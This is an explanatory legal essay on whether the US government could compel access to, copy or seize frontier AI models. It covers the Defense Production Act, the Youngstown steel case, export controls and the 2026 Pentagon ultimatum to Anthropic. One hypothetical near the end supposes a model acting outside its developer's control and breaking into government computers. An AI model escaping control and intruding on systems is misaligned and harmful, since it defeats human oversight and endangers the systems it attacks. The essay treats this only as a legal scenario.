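# Legal powers by which governments could compel access to or seize frontier AI models

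## What could a government demand from an AI developer?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones belong to a few private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Governments want to test these models, use them, keep them from rivals and possibly own a share in the companies behind them. They usually ask or pay for what they want, but in 2026 the US government also tried compulsion. In February the Department of War threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry towards national defence. In June the Commerce Department turned to export law to make the company cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Much of the law that a government might use is older than the technology, and its reach depends on which part of a model the government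 wants.

### The parts of a model and where they sit

The model's weights are the main thing a government could demand. They are the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. The developer (the company that trains and holds the model) produces them by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its answers improve. The weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

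A model's files are unusable without software that loads them onto specialised chips, converts a user's words into numbers, carries out the calculation and converts the result back into words. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and which often belong to companies other than the developer. Amazon, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic and is also a large investor in it.

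A government could also demand that a developer remove safeguards, the limits on what a model will do. Some safeguards are contract terms in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. Others are filters, separate programs that check requests and replies. Still others are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse some requests. A developer can quickly strike out a contract clause or switch off a filter, but removing a trained refusal means changing the model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a hypothetical military customer that wins the contract terms it wanted and then finds that the model still refuses its requests.

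Finally, a government could demand help from the developer's staff. According to jhallard, developers have no established method for building a leading model, and the knowledge of a handful of researchers can determine whether a company is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. Much of that knowledge is not written down.

When a customer uses a model over the internet, servers in a data centre filter the request, run it through the model's weights and return an answer. The weights never leave the servers, whether the customer is a student, a bank or an army, and the developer can log, restrict or end the service at any time. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for download, so any company with servers can host them, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes. The leading American developers do not publish even their older models,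 partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

### Six demands

In rising order of intrusion, a government could demand:

1. Information. Example: reports on how a developer trained a model, who holds the weights and how the model did in safety tests.
2. Evaluation access, meaning permission to test a model without owning a copy. Example: government cyber specialists try out a model for a month before its release.
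3. Service on the government's terms. Example: the military goes on using a model it already buys, but the developer must drop a contract ban on surveillance.
4. An altered model. Example: the developer retrains a model so that it no longer refuses to help select targets.
5. A copy of the weights. Example: the developer delivers the files to a government data centre, and an agency runs them there by itself.
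6. Control of the company's operations. Example: officials decide what the company trains and whom it serves.

The Commerce Department required AI developers to report this kind of information under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the requirement to a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president collect information from industry.

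These demands run roughly in order of how much the developer loses. It first loses some privacy, then its say over how a customer uses the model, then its exclusive hold on the weights, and finally the business. A demand that takes more from the developer is not necessarily harder to enforce legally. Handing over a copy of the weights is a larger loss than supplying an altered model, but the weights already exist and the altered model does not. In jhallard's scenario, the developer refuses to alter its model for this reason. It argues that nobody can compel it to supply a product that does not exist, and that the government could not even specify the product, because engineers do not fully understand how a model's intelligence and its trained restraint depend on each other.

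The boundaries between these demands are also blurry. Evaluation access can mean anything from typing ordinary questions to inspecting a model's internals, and developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A request to test a model without its trained refusals is therefore also a request for an altered model. Control comes in degrees as well. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Masnick, 2026) collects reports from July that President Trump wanted the government to take a financial stake in the big AI companies and that OpenAI was discussing a stake of 5 per cent. A stake of that size, offered by the company, would not by itself let officials direct the company's decisions. Board seats might, and jhallard expects a government to ask for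 them in return for rescuing a developer that government pressure had weakened.

### What governments want, and what a ban gives them

Governments would seek information and evaluation access mainly to find out how dangerous a model is, especially whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Private testers can do part of this work, but Representative Josh Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

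Military and intelligence uses give a government reason to make stronger demands. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes a US government that seeks "unfettered access" to AI for its own purposes, including warfare. Requiring the developer to provide service on the government's terms would give it some of that access. A copy of the weights would give it more, because an agency could run the model on a classified network where the developer could neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. An older model is good enough for some military work, but jhallard argues that small advantages compound in cyberwarfare, so only the newest model will do. A copied model soon becomes outdated, which gives a government a reason to want control over the people who make the next one.

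A government can deny the technology to rivals without obtaining anything itself. It can forbid a developer to release a model, export it or disclose how it works. These powers of restraint differ in kind from the six demands. The June export order made Anthropic withdraw two models, but it did not give any agency a copy of them, a contract to use them or any time to test them.

A government that can only restrict a developer can still gain access by threatening to do so. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The Center for American Progress, a think tank whose politics are usually far from Cato's, concludes that the government's testing scheme is now voluntary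 in name only. Both have a point about bargaining power, but a power to forbid exports does not become a legal power to demand a copy of a model because a company gives in. If a developer challenged the ban, the government would have to justify the restriction on exports itself.

On paper, the US government's access to AI models for testing has so far rested mainly on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the testing. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased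 models. That month, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory.

President Trump did not claim a power to demand anything from AI developers. His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it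 covers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, which promises audits and outside evaluations, is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Congress could change this. A bill that Gottheimer introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to models before release and, in general, to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democratic sponsor of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still reworking it in November, and the reworked version would expand the reporting of safety incidents.

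### What a lawyer would ask of any such order

A developer's lawyer would first check whether the official who signed an order for any of the six things had the authority to issue it. An American president has only the powers granted by the Constitution or Congress, and an agency has only those granted by Congress or delegated by a president acting under a statute. Just Security concluded that the administration could not lawfully have made its June testing framework mandatory without authority from an existing statute or a new one. Even when a statute grants a power, not every agency can use it. Presidents have delegated the Defense Production Act's power to prioritize government orders to six federal agencies, and any other agency would need its own delegation.

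The powers also differ in what triggers them. Some require a declared war, some a proclaimed emergency, and others only an official's finding that the step is necessary for national defence. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act, which makes this last requirement easy to meet. A power that allows outright seizure may be of no use in peacetime if it requires a declared war.

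The lawyer would then read the text to see what the power covers (goods, services or information, for example) and whom it binds. Whom it binds is a difficult question for AI because the parts of a model have different owners. An order to the developer may not bind the cloud company whose machines hold the weights, and an order to either company does not oblige an engineer to stay in her job.

Officials with a choice of powers also have a financial reason to restrict what a developer does rather than take its property or order its services. A government normally pays for a service it orders, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. But a restriction often costs the government nothing, even when the developer loses most of its sales.

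Finally, courts review whether officials stayed within the statute, followed its procedure and respected constitutional rights, though they tend to defer to the government on the facts of national security. For model weights, the timing of review may matter as much as its strictness. A developer can resume sales once a judge lifts a ban on release, but if a judge rules a handover unlawful after it has happened, officials keep what they learned from the weights even if they delete their copy.

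The constitutional right at stake may also depend on which part of the model the government demands. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not its weights. If courts accept this reading, which they may not, a developer could not rely on free speech to keep the weights from the government.

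### Why weights fit badly into older law

Legislators wrote most compulsory powers with goods and factories in mind, but model weights differ from these because they can be copied. A government that seizes a steel mill deprives the owner of it, and can return it when the emergency ends. If a government copies a developer's weights, the developer apparently keeps everything it had and can go on serving customers from the same files. An AI developer does resemble a steelmaker in other ways, as jhallard concedes, in that it ties up huge sums in land, power supply and machinery, and turns raw inputs into something the rest of the economy uses.

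When a government copies a developer's weights, the developer loses exclusivity, and whether the law counts that as property depends on how it classifies weights. Trade secret law seems the most natural fit, because it protects valuable information while the owner keeps it secret, and developers do keep their weights secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that its owner loses the property interest once others learn the secret. By that reasoning, a government copy might be a taking even though the developer still has the weights. A single leak from a government machine could also permanently destroy the trade secret.

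Copyright is a weaker claim. American law requires a human author, and although people write the surrounding software, a training process sets a model's weights. Patents fit no better, because an inventor has to disclose the invention to get one. Executive Order 14409 doesn't settle these questions, but it makes the government's access to models subject to "intellectual-property protection", so its drafters evidently thought there was some intellectual property to protect.

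The wording of the statutes also makes it unclear whether they cover model weights. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and older wartime laws cover "articles" and the plants that make them. A data centre is plainly a facility, and answering requests over the internet looks like a service. Model weights are harder to classify because they are a file of numbers, not a physical material like aluminium, and handing over a file once is not much of a service. A government lawyer would reply that the Defense Production Act defines materials broadly enough to include products and some technical information. A court might agree, although Congress wrote those definitions with other things in mind.

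Export law uses the broadest terms. Its "items" include software and data as well as physical goods, and Rozenshtein considers model weights the developer asset that fits it best. That fit is partly theoretical, because a Biden administration rule put weights on the export control list but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Foreign customers who use a model remotely never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would not affect them, but it would restrict the developer's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company would need to fix the problem that worried the government.

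## Can a US president seize a model without a statute?

If no statute clearly covered a developer's model weights, a president might try to seize them using the powers the Constitution gives the office. President Truman tried this with the steel industry in 1952, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. That case remains the leading decision on what a president may take from private companies without permission from Congress. The six justices in the majority disagreed about how much power a president has in an emergency, so the decision protects a developer better in some situations than in others.

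### The steel seizure

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on a new contract, and the union gave notice of a strike. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that recommended settlements, and the union postponed the strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board proposed terms, which the union accepted but the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

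A few hours before the deadline, on 8 April, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which told Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Day-to-day management hardly changed, because Sawyer directed the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies could still collect revenue and pay dividends, but Sawyer now had the power to set wages and working conditions. Truman had taken control of the companies' operations without taking ownership. Control of operations is the most intrusive of the six demands that a government could make of an AI developer.

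Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, wrote again twelve days later, and said that Congress could reject it. Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In the trial court, a government lawyer based the seizure on the president's inherent powers rather than any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judge Pine rejected the claim and on 30 April ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended that order the same day, so the government kept the mills until 2 June, when the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three.

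### The statutes Truman passed over

Three statutes gave Truman other options. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed a president to seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory military order, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the government to requisition or condemn property. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed him to ask a court to halt the strike for up to 80 days, after which he would have had to report to Congress. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either seizure statute. It called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

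Justice Clark rejected the argument that using the 1948 act would have taken too long. He pointed out that in September 1918 officials had served a compulsory order on an enamelling company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. The government never explained why it could not have used the act just as quickly against the steel companies.

These unused statutes weakened Truman's case because they made it hard to argue that he was filling a gap in the law. Congress had considered the problem and chosen its remedies. In 1947 the House had rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let presidents seize an industry to prevent a shutdown. Justice Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorised seizures of industrial or transport facilities, always with limits such as an expiry date or a defined emergency. Those limits would mean little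 if a president could seize a plant without following the statute.

### Black, Jackson and Douglas

Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress authorised this seizure. The government relied on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, but its precedents concerned officers fighting in a theatre of war, and Black held that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities. The president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorise the seizure either, because executing laws does not include making them. Black thought Truman's order resembled a statute, since it gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorised an official to write rules under it. Even if earlier presidents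 had seized businesses without permission from Congress, he wrote, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make laws.

Louis Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, observes that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Black's opinion would bar a president from taking a model's weights without a statute, but other justices were less categorical. Frankfurter declined to say what a president could do if Congress had never legislated on the matter, or if the seizure were brief and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Burton set aside the case of an imminent invasion or attack. Clark, who agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion, thought the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency when Congress has laid down no procedure for it. Clark and the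 three dissenters, four of the nine justices, accepted some emergency power to act without specific statutory authority.

Justice Jackson's concurrence became the most influential of the opinions. He sorted a president's actions by their relation to Congress:

1. With Congress. A president who acts under a statute has all of his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the action is lawful, and anyone who attacks it carries a heavy burden.
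2. In Congress's silence. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory would.
3. Against Congress's will, whether Congress has expressed it or only implied it. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by finding that the subject is beyond Congress's control.

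Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Truman had bypassed existing statutes. He also dealt with the commander-in-chief argument more fully than Black. He reasoned that because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, Congress has primary responsibility for supplying them. He found it alarming that a president could send troops abroad on his own authority and then use their needs to justify taking over industry at home. He noted that even in wartime, the Third Amendment forbids the army to house soldiers in private homes except as the law prescribes.

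As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in California, and the dissenters in the steel case quoted his words against him. He replied that the aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government, that its owners had all but consented, and that Congress had already authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders. A developer with a defence contract looks more like the aircraft company than the steelmakers did, but that resemblance would be of limited help to a president because Jackson's defence of the 1941 seizure also relied on a statute.

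Justice Douglas reached the same result from Congress's power to raise money. When the government seizes a plant, even for a week, it takes property and has to pay for it. Because only Congress can raise the money, Douglas concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure, either beforehand or by ratifying it later. No other justice joined his opinion. The dissenters answered that the owners were sure of compensation if the seizure was otherwise lawful, which is true but assumes the point in dispute. Douglas's argument covers copying an AI developer's model weights only if copying them counts as a taking.

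### The case for Truman

Chief Justice Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, started from facts the companies had not contested. The United States had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in almost two years of fighting. The secretary of defense had sworn that a stoppage would seriously curtail weapons production, and that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Nobody had offered evidence that the strike would be short.

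Vinson replied to Black that Truman was executing a mass of legislation by the only means left, rather than making policy. Congress had ordered the military build-up and had appropriated $130 billion for defence and aid to allies since June 1950. It had also passed a programme to hold down prices. A strike would wreck the build-up, and the only other way to avert one was to grant the steel companies a large price increase, which would wreck the price programme. By seizing the mills, Truman carried out both, and he told Congress at once that it could overrule him. Vinson compared the seizure to a judge's stay, which keeps things as they are until a court can decide.

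Vinson also drew on history. Lincoln seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington without a statute, and Congress later confirmed the power. Roosevelt seized the aircraft plant six months before Pearl Harbor. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld President Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands from sale, although a statute had opened them to buyers. Congress had passed seizure statutes that Truman did not use. Vinson thought it strange to infer from them that Congress meant to forbid seizures that were crucial to defence when it had allowed seizures that might not be.

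Vinson's argument is better than its three votes suggest. No statute prohibited the seizure, and the majority had to infer a prohibition from what Congress had declined to enact. A government lawyer could adapt the argument to AI if Congress had funded a military programme that depended on one company's model and the company then withdrew it. The argument is weakest where it relies on Congress's silence. If a seizure stands until Congress passes a law to end it, the president can veto that law, and his opponents then need two thirds of each house to override him.

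### How later decisions moved the line

The Court read presidential power more broadly in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. The Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats, did not authorise the president to suspend those lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling claims against foreign countries and had passed related laws that suggested it accepted such action. So a president may not need a statute that fits exactly if he can show a settled practice that Congress has accepted. It is hard to see what that practice would be for model weights. The plant seizures that Vinson listed come closest, but the Court ruled against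 Truman despite them.

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the 1977 act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had imposed tariffs under a clause that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs were lawful only if the act authorized them. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The same six described *Dames & Moore* as an exceedingly narrow decision, which weakens it as a precedent for a president who wants to rely on Congress's implied consent.

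The tariff case depended in part on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts will not read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political importance. The executive must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court had used the doctrine in 2022 against a climate rule that would have forced a national shift away from coal, and in 2023 against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

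Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine in the tariff case. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson joined the parts of the opinion that interpret the statute's words, and said that the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) implies in its headline that the whole Court used the doctrine, but the article correctly gives the number as three.

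A developer could still use Roberts's reasoning. He stressed that in half a century no president had used the act to impose a tariff. He refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, and quoted Jackson's remark in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also objected that Congress could end such an emergency only with a veto-proof majority. The same problem undermines Vinson's argument from silence.

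*Youngstown* limits a president who cites no statute, while the major questions doctrine limits one who stretches an old statute to cover something new. If a president claimed that the word "materials" in the Defense Production Act allowed him to take a developer's weights, the developer would argue that no president had ever read the word that way and that the consequences for the industry would be enormous. The government would reply that one company's files matter little compared with tariffs that it expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and that national defence is the president's own field.

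That reply might work. Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine applied with particular force because tariffs belong to Congress's power over taxation, and he left room to treat other powers that touch foreign affairs differently. Justice Kavanaugh's principal dissent, joined by Thomas and Alito, proposed an exception for foreign affairs. Kagan and Sotomayor have criticised the doctrine in earlier cases. A developer therefore could not count on five votes for the doctrine in a national security case. It would do better to argue that the words of the statute do not grant the power claimed, since all six justices in the majority relied on that ground in the tariff case.

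### A president orders agents to copy the weights

Suppose that in peacetime the military wants a developer's newest model for cyber operations, and the developer refuses to hand over the weights. The president sends federal agents to a data centre to copy them, citing only his power as commander in chief.

The president claims no statute, so he is not acting with Congress's authorization. The government would argue that Congress has been silent, since it has never considered whether officials may copy a model's weights and no vote like the one in 1947 rules this out. The developer would argue that Congress has for decades set conditions on how the government may obtain what it needs for defence, and that the president has avoided them. I think most courts would find the developer's argument stronger, though its case is less clear than the steelmakers' was.

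Congress could make the answer clearer. If the House voted down Gottheimer's bill on testing before release, the developer could cite that vote as a parallel to the one in 1947. If Congress enacted the bill, a court could infer that Congress had chosen testing and withheld any power to take a copy. A bill that died in committee would be much weaker evidence of what Congress intended.

Even if Congress has said nothing on the matter, the order would probably fail. The president wants the model as a military supply, and Jackson considered supplying the armed forces to be Congress's power. He wrote that, without support in law, a commander in chief may not seize property merely because it is important, or even essential, to the armed forces.

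If Congress declared war, the declaration would help the president mainly by bringing wartime statutes into force, and an order under one of those would have congressional authorization. If he still cited only his command of the armed forces, Jackson's point about the Third Amendment would apply, because the Constitution requires a law even to quarter soldiers in private houses during a war. Judges would be more sympathetic, however. Burton distinguished the steel seizure from a military command to a nation fighting a total war, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressed no view in the tariff case on a president's inherent wartime powers.

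An attack in progress would strengthen the government's case more, for example if a foreign state were shutting down power stations through their computer networks and officials believed the model could find the flaw in time. Burton left this situation open, and Douglas put seizures in the course of military operations in a separate class. *United States v. Russell* (1872), which arose from the Army's seizure of three river steamers during the Civil War, also supports the government. The Court accepted that officers may take private property without the owner's consent in extreme necessity, but the government had to prove the emergency and pay the owner. That reasoning would support using the model during the attack, but it gives much less support for keeping the copy afterwards.

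In a last variation, the model has begun to act outside its developer's control and is breaking into government computers. The president now wants to stop a harm rather than obtain a supply, so Jackson's argument about supplying armies no longer applies. The government would argue that the president can protect federal institutions on his own authority, citing *In re Neagle* (1890), in which the Court held that a president needed no specific statute to assign a bodyguard to a justice. This may be the president's best case for sending agents into a data centre, but it supports only cutting the model off from the network or shutting down the machines it runs on. Officials would need another reason to take a copy away, such as studying how the model got out of control, and they would have to explain why they could not study it where it was.

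### Where Youngstown might not hold

The steel companies won because Congress had legislated on labour disputes in detail. A president facing a new kind of danger from AI could argue that Congress had provided no procedure for it. Under Clark's reasoning, the president's power to act would then depend on how grave the situation was. The dissenters would have let the president act to protect programmes that Congress had passed. Those four justices took these views in a dispute over wages, so a president facing a credible threat of mass casualties might well persuade a fifth.

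Judges would also be reluctant to dispute the president's factual claims. Vinson assumed, without deciding, that courts may examine the basis for a president's finding that an emergency exists, but saw no reason to do so. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts could not review such a declaration at all. A developer would know its own model better than the government's witnesses did, but it could not easily answer classified evidence about an enemy's plans.

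Perhaps the greatest weakness of court review is that it can come too late. Judge Pine ruled for the steel companies within about three weeks, yet the government held the mills for almost eight. The tariffs likewise stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision because lower courts had paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Federal agents could finish copying model weights before the developer's lawyers reached a courthouse. Truman told Congress about his order the next morning, but a president who wanted secrecy would not.

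Agents who seized a model would run some legal risk themselves. After an Army officer seized a wagon train during the Mexican War, the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against him personally because no emergency had justified the seizure. Congress then paid the judgment for him.

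## Could the Defense Production Act force a developer to serve the government?

A president acting under a statute would be in a much stronger position than Truman was in 1952, and the Defense Production Act is the obvious statute to try. Since the Korean War, administrations have used it for purposes as different as building missiles and speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Title I contains its main powers of compulsion. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but did not. Whether an order would have been lawful would have depended on exactly what it told the company to do.

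### What Title I allows

*Priority in contracts and orders*, section 4511 of the U.S. Code, allows the president to require companies to perform defence contracts ahead of their other work. To secure that priority, he may require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks the national defence needs. Congress added "services" in 1991, which helps the government apply the law to frontier AI models, since customers mostly use them over the internet.

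For an AI developer, priority would mean running the military's requests first when chips are short. Compelled acceptance would mean that a developer that had refused to serve the Pentagon would have to take it as a customer. Allocation would let officials decide how much computing capacity each user gets.

Title I does not require a war or a declared emergency. The president need only deem the step necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the U.S. Code (2023) defines to include energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A contract for battlefield software easily falls within that definition, and a contract for a model that searches power companies' networks for weaknesses probably does too.

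The definition of "services" is just as wide. It covers any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", and the president can designate which technologies are critical. But the power to give contracts priority does not cover employment contracts. This exclusion matters a good deal for AI, because officials could order a company to do a job but could not use that power to order a particular researcher to stay and do it.

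Towards the end of the Korean War, Congress also restricted the use of Title I in the civilian economy. Under section 4511(b), the president may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

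The statute requires these findings only when the government sets out to control general distribution, which an order for one agency's supplies does not do, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition of using Title I at all. The NDIA, a defence industry association, says the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a priority rating, and it would be strange if each needed a presidential finding of scarcity. When a president does need the findings, they can be brief. In March 2020 President Trump found in one sentence that ventilators, protective equipment and other medical resources met the test.

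Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that disobeys it risks much larger penalties for contempt.

The Act protects companies from damages claims for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a developer slows down a bank's service under an order to make room for the Army, for example, the bank cannot recover damages. A developer that gives in to a threat is less certain of this protection because it has no order to point to. But in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that informal official pressure to put Vietnam War orders first could excuse the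 late delivery of airliners.

### How a rated order would reach a developer

Suppose the Army wants a year's access to a developer's best model for planning supply convoys, and the developer would rather not sell. A rated order is a government order that a company must accept and fill ahead of other work. The procedure for it is in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 700 of the Commerce Department's rules. It would run roughly as follows:

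1. Authority. Executive Order 13603, which the U.S. Code reprints, divides the Title I powers among agencies by type of resource. Commerce has everything that the order does not assign to another agency, which would include AI models, and it allows the Pentagon to place rated orders.
2. Rating. The Army marks its order DO or DX. A company must schedule DO orders ahead of commercial work where it needs to in order to deliver on time, and DX orders ahead of both. The secretary of defense grants DX ratings to very few programmes.
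3. Contents. The order has to carry the rating, a specific delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the recipient must follow the rules in Part 700.
4. Answer. In the 2019 edition of the rules, the developer has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, and it must give reasons for a rejection. An order for emergency preparedness can set a deadline of a few hours.
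5. Performance. The developer reschedules other work as necessary. It also passes the rating on to suppliers it needs, such as the cloud company whose chips run the model.

Under the rule in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, the developer must accept and fill a rated order regardless of its other orders. It may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but it cannot use a conflict with commercial work as an excuse.

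The developer may also refuse on the optional grounds in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019):

- The buyer will not meet the developer's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the developer does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The developer makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
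- The buyer is a private company that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department order under the Act or a related statute.

These would matter a great deal against the convoy contract, but only if the Army wanted terms that no other customer gets.

Even then, the developer could not rely completely on these refusals, because the rule allows them only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The department can issue a directive, which takes precedence over every other order the developer has. The developer can request an exception for exceptional hardship, but it must obey while officials consider the request. A directive cannot go beyond the Act, however. If Title I covers only products that a company already supplies, Commerce cannot lawfully direct it to supply something else.

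### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited certain uses, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memorandum that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to keep selling Claude but would not drop its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

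On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its technology on those terms. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage defence contractors from using its products. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the two threats conflict, because an order under the Act presupposes that the military needs Claude, while the label treats Claude as a danger to it.

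Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The government did not issue an order under the Act, so no court ruled on whether Title I would have supported one.

Based on the available reporting, Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. That would have gone much further than the Biden administration, which had used the Act's separate power to gather information from AI companies. But the earlier use would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

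The threat could have worked without an order. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has written about the Act, observes that the availability of a possible power is sometimes enough leverage. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work too. If an order had come, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Because defying an order could lead to prison, that is a much safer course for executives than refusing and contesting the order at a criminal trial.

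### Whether the product must already exist

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I can make a company supply something it does not already make. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. The statute's text partly supports this view, since the president may impose a contract on any person he finds "capable" of performing it, and a company can be capable of making things it has never sold.

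Baker does not think the Act's text lets the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. If Congress had wanted that, he argues, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rule partly supports him, because it normally lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Officials can override the rule, but they reserved that power for themselves, so it is weak evidence of what Congress authorised.

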